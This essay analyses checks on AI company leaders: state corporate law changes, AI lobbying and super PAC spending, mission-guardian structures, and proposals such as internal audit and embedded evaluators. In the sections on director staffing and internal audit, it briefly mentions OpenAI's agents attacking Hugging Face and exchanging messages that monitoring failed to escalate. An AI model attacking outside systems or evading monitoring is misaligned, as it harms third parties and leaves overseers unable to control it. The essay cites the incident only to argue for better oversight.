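A founder with enough votes can shape a company's charter, but the charter has to comply with the law, and company leaders lobby to change the law too. Some of this lobbying protects a leader against shareholders, directors and courts, and some protects the company against regulators or rivals, whoever runs it. One way to tell which kind it is is to ask whether the company would want the law just as much if a new chief executive were taking over next month. If it wouldn't, the lobbying is for the current leader.

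By this test, the fights over corporate law are mostly about leaders, and the fights over AI law are mostly about companies.

### Delaware's Senate Bill 21

In March 2025, Delaware changed its rules on deals between a company and the people who control it. Suppose a founder controls an AI company, owns 10% of it, and wants it to pay $10 billion for another of the founder's businesses, worth $8 billion. The founder would gain $1.8 billion, and the other shareholders would lose the same amount.

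In 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court held in *In re Match Group* that the founder needed approval from both independent directors and the other shareholders to avoid having to prove in court that such a deal was fair. Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) made either approval enough, unless the founder is buying out all the other shareholders. The law firm Skadden (2026) now advises companies to get at least one.

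A founder will usually find the directors easier to persuade. The board picks the committee that reviews the deal, and a founder with voting control can replace the board. The law also presumes that directors of a listed company are independent if the board has judged them so under exchange rules. Coles and colleagues' results suggest, however, that this label is a weak guide to how hard a director will push back.

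SB 21 also narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder to exclude anyone with less than a third of the votes, unless they can choose most of the board. In January 2024, a Delaware judge had found that Elon Musk controlled Tesla in the decision over his own pay, although he held only about 22% of the votes. He would not have counted as a controlling shareholder under the new definition.

SB 21's other main change is that shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can mostly inspect only formal company records, such as board minutes, before they sue. They would now struggle to get evidence like the texts that revealed how Sam Altman negotiated his return to OpenAI. They could still demand emails and texts later in a lawsuit, but a judge may dismiss the suit for lack of evidence before it gets that far.

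Delaware's legislature passed the bill in response to controversial court decisions, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* by Neff, Gerber and colleagues. The best known was the 2024 ruling that cancelled Musk's Tesla pay package of about $56 billion. Musk moved Tesla and SpaceX to Texas that year. Early in 2025, the press reported that Meta was considering leaving Delaware too. CNBC later reported, using public records, that Governor Matt Meyer had met Meta's representatives within days of those reports, and that a law firm that represented Tesla had helped draft the bill.

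Supporters reasonably argued that controlling shareholders sometimes offer deals that help everyone, such as a loan when no bank will lend, and that under *Match* even a fair deal could attract a costly lawsuit. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) calls the new rules "common-sense protections for directors". Opponents called the measure the billionaires' bill. Some academics argued that it unconstitutionally limited the Court of Chancery's powers, as *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026) recounts.

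On February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected the constitutional challenge to the law and let it apply to deals made before it passed. The court decided only that the legislature had the power to do this, so the ruling isn't evidence that shareholders are better off.

SB 21 mainly protects leaders, because most of the benefit goes to people who control a company and want to do business with it. It also gives companies somewhat more predictable law, which any chief executive might want.

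### Texas and the threat to leave

Texas went further two months later. *Texas Senate Bill 29* lets a listed company set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of its shares, that a shareholder must own to bring a derivative suit. In these suits, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers. Delaware has no minimum stake for ordinary derivative suits.

Tesla adopted the full 3% threshold the day after Governor Greg Abbott signed the law. Its shares were then worth about $1 trillion, so a shareholder needed roughly $30 billion of stock to sue. Few investors own that much, and most that do are large fund managers, which rarely bring such suits. SpaceX is also a Texas company and can use the same rule.

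The law has other provisions that help directors and officers. Foley & Lardner's *Passage of Senate Bill 29 Positions Texas as a Leading State* (2025) explains that companies can waive jury trials in internal disputes and that the law writes the business judgment rule into statute. Abbott cited Musk's fight over his Tesla pay as a catalyst for the reforms, according to Dykema's *Corporate Law Overhaul*. The bill was meant to make Texas "the corporate law capital of America", according to an official analysis from the Texas Legislature. A new chief executive would get the same protection, but it would still be against the company's own shareholders, so this law also favors company leaders.

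Competition between states for incorporations gives founders leverage over Delaware. A single departure costs the state very little, because it charges its largest listed companies at most $250,000 a year in franchise tax. But Delaware gets roughly a quarter of its revenue from the incorporation business, and its politicians worry that if one famous company leaves, hundreds will follow.

Founders with voting control can threaten to move their companies out of Delaware more credibly than other chief executives can. A move needs the approval of the board and a majority of the shareholders' votes. An ordinary chief executive would have to persuade investors to give up some of their rights, but Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes at Meta to provide the shareholder approval alone. In February 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court also made moving easier when it ruled in a case about TripAdvisor that judges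 should normally defer to a board's decision to leave.

Founders who never threatened to leave also benefit, because Delaware changed the law for every company incorporated there, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21* (2026) describes the bill as "designed to counter any notion that there is a DExit wave". DExit refers to companies leaving Delaware. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz still announced in July 2025 that it was moving to Nevada.

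In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package. *Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues) groups this ruling with SB 21 as steps that protect the state's pro-business reputation. The judges gave legal reasons, and there is no evidence that they gave in to pressure. Still, a founder who loses the next big case could reasonably conclude from the past two years that moving a company out of Delaware is an effective response.

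Competition between states may also help shareholders. If investors think Texas law makes a company riskier, they will pay less for its shares, and a founder who needs to raise money will bear part of that cost. This is a decent check on founders who are about to sell stock, but it does much less to restrain those who already have enough money and voting control.

### Lobbying over AI law

AI companies used to spend little on lobbying the US government, but their spending is rising fast. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025 (Quartz, 2026). Both companies still spend much less than Meta, which spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta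 tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent 61% more on lobbying in the third quarter than a year earlier. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

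These totals do not show what the companies asked for. Anthropic's disclosures cover export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), but a company can report the same amount whether it lobbies for or against a safety standard.

The companies' positions on particular laws are more informative. Three measures have mattered most:

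| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety disclosure and whistleblowers | Endorsed it | Did not formally oppose it, but asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| New York's RAISE Act, a 2025 law on safety plans and incident reports | Welcomed it on signing | Welcomed it on signing, but wanted a federal law |
| A 2025 proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI | Opposed it | Supported it |

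Google also supported the proposal in Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have argued against letting each state write its own rules, as *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes. They have a point, because fifty different reporting forms would cost a company money without making any model safer. But Congress had no federal safety law to replace the state ones, so the proposal would have left a gap. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

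Most of this lobbying protects companies regardless of who runs them. A new chief executive of Google would dislike having different rules in each of the fifty states as much as the present one does.

Provisions on whistleblowers and disclosure are different because they can also weaken a leader's hold on the board. OpenAI's old directors relied on two of Altman's subordinates for much of their evidence against him. If the law protects employees who report a serious danger and requires the company to report major accidents to the state, directors have sources of information that the chief executive does not control. Blocking SB 53 would have denied directors those sources in California.

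Anthropic cited SB 53's whistleblower protections as one reason for endorsing the bill. This is fairly good evidence that its leaders were willing to accept some scrutiny, but they already published much of what the law requires, so they gave up less than a more secretive company would have.

Lobbying also changed the RAISE Act. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, and after the technology industry objected, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version before signing it in December. Among other changes, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Neither fine would matter much by itself to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but with the smaller one, the law relies more on bad publicity to deter violations.

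### Election spending

The industry spent far more on elections than these companies spent on lobbying. Much of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections.

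| Group | Main backers | Money | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one national rulebook | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Started with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left | Its main target lost a primary; its biggest bet in a competitive general election, $4.8 million on a Senate seat in South Carolina, failed |
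| Public First, which wants stronger safeguards | Anthropic and other donors, including Dario Amodei | About $15 million on its most expensive race | Its candidate in that race lost |
| Meta's four state election groups | Meta | $65 million committed | No overall count |
| California Leads, which backs moderate Democrats for the state legislature | Mostly Meta and Google | $17 million | Nearly all of the candidates it and similar groups favoured won |

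The two national networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who came second in the Democratic primary in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Bores told Pluribus News that the race had moved AI from "a minor or latent issue" to the forefront of politics (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

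Leading the Future became more cautious after that. Shortly before the November vote, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Groups that mostly back favourites will win most of their races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for the AI groups. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

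Technology money seems to have done better in California's legislative races. Wolffe (2026) reports in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* that interest groups spent $9.2 million in one primary to attack Ada Briceño, a labour leader, and promote Mark Pulido, a more business-friendly Democrat. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and a cryptocurrency billionaire. Briceño had led in internal polls but did not get past the primary, which she blamed on the spending.

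Most voters know little about candidates for a state legislature, so advertising can matter more there than in a high-profile race for Congress. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* reports that these groups mostly won by boosting Democrats in safe Democratic districts, where the party's candidate was likely to win in November. If the spending decided who that candidate was, it may have changed the legislature more than the November results suggest.

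All of this spending mainly protects companies, but only some of it came from company funds. Brockman and Amodei gave their own money, while Meta itself spent $65 million. Zuckerberg owns 13.5% of Meta, so he bears about $9 million of that and the other shareholders bear the rest.

Anthropic also gave company money to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the super PACs. It announced a $20 million donation in February 2026, and a second of the same size followed in July. At the rate Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter, $40 million would pay for about five years of it. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but a nonprofit that gets $20 million for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

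### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, OpenAI used subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence) to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. The subpoenas were part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit.

OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered the subpoena to his home. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees, and was using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. The Midas Project, another watchdog, said OpenAI had asked the group for records of whom it had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

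Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case without fully disclosing who funded it. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was behind the criticism. Kwon also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested changes.

This explains some of the requests much better than others. A company sued by a rival can fairly ask whether the rival funds groups that support the lawsuit. But messages to legislators about a safety bill would reveal little about Musk's money, and The Midas Project had taken no part in the case. Joshua Achiam, then an OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

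Subpoenas can affect who lobbies, although they are not lobbying themselves. A $50,000 legal bill for answering one would barely matter to OpenAI, but it might force a group with a handful of staff to drop a campaign. Any chief executive of OpenAI would have wanted evidence to use against Musk. The questions about the restructuring, however, come closer to protecting the company's leaders, because the restructuring settled who could appoint and remove OpenAI's directors.

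### Whether this is regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry repeatedly bends the rules meant to govern it towards its own interests and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule may be worth $100 million to one company and cost each of 100 million people $2. The public loses twice as much as the company gains, but no individual has a good reason to spend a day fighting a rule that costs them $2.

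Industries sometimes favor good laws, so the passage of a law an industry likes is not enough to show capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), ask for evidence that the industry meant to shift the rules and acted to do so, and that the result was worse for the public.

| Campaign | Whom it mainly protects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's SB 21 | Leaders | Passed, and upheld in court |
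| Texas's Senate Bill 29 | Leaders | Passed |
| Opposition to the RAISE Act | Companies | Passed in a weaker form |
| The 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws | Companies, and leaders where it would have removed whistleblower and disclosure rules | Failed |
| Spending on congressional races | Companies | Mostly poor value |
| Spending on California's legislature | Companies | Mostly successful |

SB 21 is the most plausible example of capture. Powerful companies threatened to leave, the governor met one of them, and the law then changed in their favour. It is less clear whether this left the public worse off, because *Match* may have gone too far and investors gain from predictable law. But the main losers are small shareholders spread across the country, who cannot vote in Delaware elections and individually have little at stake.

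The industry seems to have captured AI law only partly, if at all. It got lower fines in New York and may have helped choose some of California's legislators. But it lost the fight in Congress by 98 votes, and its spending had poor results in the races the public watched. The industry was also divided, which made it easier for lawmakers to hear both sides.

Companies have a good defence of lobbying itself. Few legislators know how to test whether a model can break into a computer network, and the people who do mostly work for AI companies. A law written without them could easily require useless paperwork and miss the real danger. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, report the industry's view that technology companies advocate for themselves like any other interest group.

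Companies' expertise is a strong reason to let them testify and comment on drafts, but it does not justify everything in the table. Some of the advertising against Bores attacked his former job at the software company Palantir, and voters learned nothing about AI safety from those attacks. Lawmakers also gain no technical knowledge from a company's threat to leave Delaware. Companies choose which facts to share, so lawmakers learn most when they can check one company's account against a rival's or an independent researcher's.

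Support for regulation can be self-interested too. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, said in the New York Post story *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". A rule that costs every AI company $10 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 20% from one that earns $50 million.

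This objection is weaker for the laws that Anthropic has supported. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens Anthropic and its largest rivals and mostly spares small developers. Anthropic could still gain if customers came to treat compliance as a seal of approval, or if a later law extended the same duties to start-ups. A fair test of its motives would be whether it also supports rules that would burden it more than its rivals, such as a limit on using AI to improve AI, which Anthropic plans to do according to its prospectus.

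## Checks built into the company

The law limits what company leaders can do, though they can lobby to change it. Companies can also build checks into their own structure. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the most powerful of these are the mission guardians, meaning the directors of the OpenAI Foundation and the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Guardians who answer to nobody

Critics usually worry that guardians will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that they may also do too much. Shareholders can vote out ordinary directors, who often own shares and so lose money from bad decisions. Guardians, whom Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals", face neither pressure. They choose their own successors, and no company can pay them by results, because there is no agreed measure of how much a company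 benefits humanity.

Guardians can harm investors without failing, since giving up profit for the mission is part of their job. They have clearly failed if they harm investors and also set back the mission as they themselves understand it, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Suppose guardians cancel a product they think is dangerous, though it would have earned $1 billion. If the product never appears, investors lose that money but the world is safer. If the engineers build it at a less careful rival instead, investors still lose the money and the world is no safer.

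Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combine outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, but both want much the same thing as investors because they rely on the company's profits to fund work such as a school or medical research.

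### The Ben & Jerry's boycott

When Unilever, a maker of food and household goods, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board on which independent directors held nine of the eleven seats and chose their own successors. These directors had authority over the brand's integrity and its "social mission", while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. The directors say that in 2008 they talked Unilever out of closing a factory in Vermont.

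In July 2020, the directors told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. By May 2021, they had concluded that selling ice cream in the West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity. That July, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger. Israeli law bars companies from refusing to sell in particular places, so Zinger could not stop selling in the territories while continuing to sell in Israel.

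Most of the backlash hit Unilever. Its market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, and at least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities. New York's fund alone sold $111 million of shares. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who had urged Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott, joined its board in July 2022. Jope announced his retirement two months later.

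The boycott also failed to stop sales in the territories. The directors had tried to end Zinger's licence, but in June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving him permanent ownership of the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever and won some concessions in a settlement, including $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. They sued again in 2024 over how Unilever had carried out that settlement.

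Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025. The new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, limited Ben & Jerry's independent directors to nine years on the board, including years already served. This removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct, leaving only the parent's two appointees. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

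The directors' own aim clearly suffered, but the $10 billion is a poor estimate of what they cost Unilever. That sum was roughly 6% of the company's value, and Unilever published disappointing results around the same time. Press reports blamed rising commodity costs for the fall in the share price, and linked Jope's departure to a failed deal with the drug company GSK as well as to Peltz's arrival. Fried is also not a complete outsider, because he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to a dispute that the paper covers.

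### Whether OpenAI's old board caused double trouble

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the firing of Sam Altman in 2023. OpenAI's investors nearly lost their whole investment when the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned, most of the directors who had opposed him left, and researchers with a reputation for caution, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually started rival companies. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

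This case fits the theory less well than Ben & Jerry's does. WilmerHale found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, and Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had other motives. Murati also helped to bring Altman back, so her later departure is weak evidence that the firing backfired. The directors put investors' money at risk, but investors ended up much richer.

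Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will do anything similar soon. The directors were presumably appointed partly because they seemed unlikely to, and OpenAI now has strong competitors, so holding it back would benefit the public less. The longer-term risk is harder to judge, because guardians choose their successors and circumstances change. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, few people would have expected the ice cream company's directors to fight Unilever over the Middle East.

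### The case for a kill switch

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's original design, in which a large majority of shareholders could end the trustees' powers. They expect this kill switch to work mainly as a deterrent. Investors should rarely need to use it, because trustees who know it exists will avoid reckless decisions. If humanity were really in danger, investors would probably leave the trustees alone, either because they agreed with the trustees or because they feared public anger and government intervention.

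That is plausible when the danger is obvious. But if the trustees believe a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and most investors put it at 0.1%, the investors will think a long delay unreasonable, even if the trustees are right. A kill switch therefore weakens guardians most in the kind of disagreement where they are most useful.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the switch reduces guardians' power to protect the public. They do not claim to know whether society would be better off if investors could remove OpenAI's guardians. They show much more convincingly that powerful guardians are risky for investors than that such guardians are bad for everyone else.

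### The case that guardians do too little

As Fried and Reiter describe it, the 2025 Harvard Law Review note *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes the more familiar criticism that employees paid in shares, whom it calls "superstakeholders", will care more about profit than about the mission. It concludes that a drift towards profit may be inevitable.

Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, explains why formal control may not be enough to stop this. An AI company needs money, computing power and expertise, so the people who supply them have influence regardless of the charter. Even guardians who care only about the public may give way if the company would otherwise fail. They may also lack the knowledge to use their power well. An outsider with no shares has less reason than an engineer who founded the company to ignore a danger, but may be less able to spot it.

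Weiss is also sceptical of limits on investors' profits, which OpenAI had until 2025. A large technology company may invest to get early access to a model or to sell computing power, and a cap on its returns does not affect those benefits. A cap can also encourage short-term thinking. If investors can receive at most $100 million and the company could already pay that, they gain nothing by waiting two years for a safer product that would earn more.

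Anthropic's trust shows how voting rules can weaken guardians who hold a board majority. Under an earlier charter, some board decisions could require either 61% of the directors or the consent of a director whom investors had elected. The trust's four directors make up only 57% of the seven-member board. By October 2026 the charter no longer contained this rule, though loops thought a private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

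Guardians can overreach and still be ineffective, as when OpenAI's old directors took the most drastic step available to them but lacked the support to make it last. Guardians with good information and smaller powers, such as ordering a one-month delay, might achieve more and have less reason to use drastic powers.

### What three companies can show

Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have had guardians whom investors could not remove. Both had a public crisis, though the one at Ben & Jerry's came after 21 years. Counting OpenAI from 2019, when it first took on investors, the two companies had two crises in about 25 years combined. If the risk is the same every year, that record is compatible with anything from a crisis every four years to one every century.

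The three cases also lack a comparison group. Ordinary boards have ruinous fights too, so these cases cannot show whether guardians have more of them. Successful guardians may also go unnoticed, because a dangerous release that someone quietly stopped does not make the news. Anthropic's calmer history is equally weak evidence for the kill switch, since the trust's appointees did not make up a majority of the board until April 2026. Fried and Reiter offer several possible explanations for the calm and say they do not know which is right.

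The potential benefits of guardians are also far larger in AI than in ice cream. If guardians had a 1% chance of preventing a disaster that would cost the world $20 trillion, their expected benefit would be $200 billion, more than twice OpenAI's value when the board fired Altman. But Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies will achieve little if competitors take up the projects they block. This seems a stronger objection to relying on guardians than the history of Ben & Jerry's.

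### Who should hold the switch

Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic gave its founders extra votes, when each of the seven founders appeared to own slightly less than 2% of the company. They noted that the founders together could make it harder for other investors to use the kill switch, and expected this ability to fade as Anthropic sold more shares. Instead, the founders received 50.1% of the general vote, which new share sales cannot dilute.

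If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust, the kill switch is largely in the hands of the people the trust supervises. Trustees who fear its use will try to avoid upsetting the founders, which is not the kind of discipline Fried and Reiter had in mind. A kill switch can protect investors from bad guardians, but this one could also shield the company's leaders from trustees who supervise them well.

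Anthropic could reduce this problem by leaving founders and employees out of any vote to end the trust. If outside shareholders held 40% of the shares, for example, and the vote required three-quarters of those shares, holders of 30% of the company would have to agree. Some of those investors might want a weaker trust for quick profits. A six-month waiting period and a duty to publish reasons would give the trustees time to answer and the public time to object.

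### Other designs

Boards can also be strengthened without giving anyone power over investors. The table shows which of an incumbent leader's advantages each design would reduce.

| Design | Leader's advantage | Use at frontier AI companies | Test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately staffed board | Controls what directors know | No public evidence of one at the OpenAI Foundation | No known test |
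| Independent chair | Controls the board's agenda | OpenAI has one | No known clash with Altman |
| Internal audit | Controls what directors know | Common at listed companies, but it may not cover model safety | Studied mostly at other kinds of company |
| Protected staff channels | Controls employees' careers | California law protects some whistleblowers | Hard to judge, since reports are usually private |
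| Evaluators with employee-level access | Controls what outsiders see | Anthropic and OpenAI promised it in September 2026 | Too recent to judge |
| Published decision records | Can obscure who was responsible | OpenAI publishes who approves releases, but not full records | No known test of full records |
| Term limits | Stays while supervisors grow too close | Anthropic's trustees have one-year terms but no limit on renewal | Ben & Jerry's new parent used one to remove guardians |
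| Succession plan | Is hard to replace | Usually confidential | OpenAI in 2023 and Nvidia in 2026 had no permanent successor ready |

### Better information for directors

A board could hire its own analysts and lawyers, who would answer to the directors and have access to the company's systems. At OpenAI in 2023, such staff could have looked into Altman's statements without depending on two of his subordinates. Ten people at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, which is within the range experts gave for the cost of the computing OpenAI used to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

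The staff would need a budget that the chief executive could not cut. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic pays a modest amount towards its trust's expenses. At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors alleged that Unilever had refused to pay them during their dispute. Fixing the staff's budget several years ahead would make it harder to pressure them by withholding money.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes that these developers set up internal audit teams, which many banks and other listed companies already have. In the usual arrangement, the teams that build products manage the risks, and specialists in areas such as security or compliance advise and challenge them. A separate group of internal auditors then examines whether these arrangements work. The auditors are company employees, but they report to the board, usually through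 its audit committee, not to senior managers.

Internal auditors might have helped before the attack on Hugging Face. One team had discovered the agents' messages, but the leaders who dealt with the July crash never learned of the discovery. An auditor assigned to find gaps in monitoring could have asked which tests the monitoring missed and told the board.

Research that Schuett cites associates internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This may be because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors, and the findings may not apply to AI safety, since checking whether a model is safe is harder than checking an invoice. Schuett also warns that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the results depend on the auditors' ability. Listed AI companies probably have internal auditors for their accounts, but those auditors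 may not examine dangerous models. Few Alphabet shareholders supported a proposal to add AI oversight to the audit committee's duties.

Employees often notice a problem before auditors do, but their managers control their pay and promotion. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. A channel that bypassed the chief executive and kept names confidential might have given OpenAI's directors evidence from ten people instead of two, which would have made it easier to publish examples without exposing anyone. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so the board would need someone to investigate them before it acted.

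California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes retaliation riskier for the company. But legal protection is not enough if the report goes first to the executive it concerns.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls this a good but insufficient step. A visiting tester may see only a finished model and the documents the company selects, while someone with an employee's access could learn about a failed test the day it happened.

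Amodei compared the plan to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the plan lacks three features of bank supervision. A bank cannot stop paying its supervisors when it dislikes their findings. The supervisors have a series of steps to follow, from a question to a warning to an order. They can also act, for example by freezing a product.

The paper proposes that AI companies pay for evaluators through a common fund run by an independent body. An evaluator's concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a deadline at each step. One person who did not report to the chief executive could halt any action on a short, published list, such as a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment.

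A contract could set this up before any law required it. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks examined one another through a shared clearing house, which could suspend or expel a member. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a company could withdraw from the contract just when a stop would cost it the most.

Supervisors may also fail to use the powers they have. The Swiss financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

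An evaluator who can stop a training run would be a kind of mission guardian, so Fried and Reiter's worry about unaccountable power applies to evaluators too. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit the danger with fixed terms, a quick appeal and short emergency stops that only the independent body could extend. Mistakenly stopping a run for two weeks would be expensive, but much easier to reverse than dismissing a chief executive.

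### Published decision records

Rosenbacke and colleagues think companies should start by keeping records of major decisions, which they can do alone. Before each decision, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether it could still reverse the decision. It would add the outcome later. The company would publish a summary naming the person who made the decision but keep the objectors' names confidential. At OpenAI, such records could have shown how long the delays requested by Zico Kolter's committee lasted.

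The paper also proposes that companies publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If the building time fell from twelve months to three while a proper review still took four, the company would be building models faster than anyone could check them. That would be a good reason to ask which problems remained unresolved when the next model started training, though it would not prove that any model was dangerous.

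Publishing records costs much less than pausing and reveals little that helps competitors. But managers could write the records to make themselves look good, or choose whichever decision was easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the theories they draw on do not show that their measures will work. Three of them develop tools for this kind of decision review, so they stand to benefit if companies adopt it.

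### Chairs, term limits and successors

A chair usually sets the board's agenda and can arrange for directors to meet without the chief executive. In 2023, OpenAI's chair was Greg Brockman, an employee and ally of Altman, so the directors who fired Altman planned it without Brockman. Bret Taylor, the current chair, is independent, although he joined through the deal that brought Altman back. Anthropic's chair is Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, and its lead independent director is Reed Hastings. An independent chair still needs good judgement. Mittal was independent of Unilever when she led the Ben & Jerry's board into the boycott.

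Term limits can remove directors who have grown too close to management, but they can also help a chief executive who outlasts the directors. Under a nine-year limit, OpenAI would lose Adam D'Angelo in 2027. Apart from Altman, he is the only director who joined before Altman became chief executive, and he voted to fire Altman. A limit on directors would work better if the chief executive also had a term limit or had no say in choosing replacement directors.

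The renewable one-year terms at Anthropic's trust do not have the same effect, because a trustee who gets on with the others could stay for decades and one who annoys them could be gone within a year. The Ben & Jerry's case also suggests that a company should set any limit at the start and prevent either side from changing it alone during a dispute.

A succession plan deals with the problem that Shleifer and Vishny described, in which a leader becomes too hard to replace. If preparation reduces the disruption of a change, a board can replace a leader it would otherwise have to keep.

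To prepare, directors would need to get to know several candidates without the chief executive present and keep an emergency plan up to date. They could also offer key staff retention pay that did not depend on who was in charge. The temporary replacement should see the evidence and agree to defend the decision before the board announces it. OpenAI's directors appointed Murati without getting that agreement, and within days she was trying to bring Altman back.

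Nvidia was not much better prepared when Jensen Huang resigned in 2026, since its board had only begun looking for a permanent replacement. Neither case shows how a well-prepared succession would go. Boards usually keep their plans confidential, so other AI companies may be better prepared than these two were. SpaceX's board has no power to dismiss Elon Musk, so even an excellent succession plan would be useful only if he left voluntarily or could no longer do the job.

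## Checks by courts, attorneys general and legislatures

Checks inside a company work only if people there are willing to use them. Courts, attorneys general and legislatures can act without the consent of a founder or board, but each only on particular grounds, and usually only after something has gone wrong.

| Check | Who can start it | What they must show | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
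| Suit for breach of fiduciary duty | A shareholder | Disloyalty, bad faith or gross carelessness | Damages, usually for the company, or a court order | Judges defer to directors |
| Suit over a PBC's balancing | Shareholders who together own enough stock | That directors were uninformed, had a personal stake or made a decision no sensible person would approve | Mostly a court order | People whom the company harms cannot use it |
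| Suit over a charity's mission | The attorney general and a few insiders | Misuse of the charity's assets or departure from its purpose | Orders to return assets, change conduct or replace directors | Depends heavily on one official |
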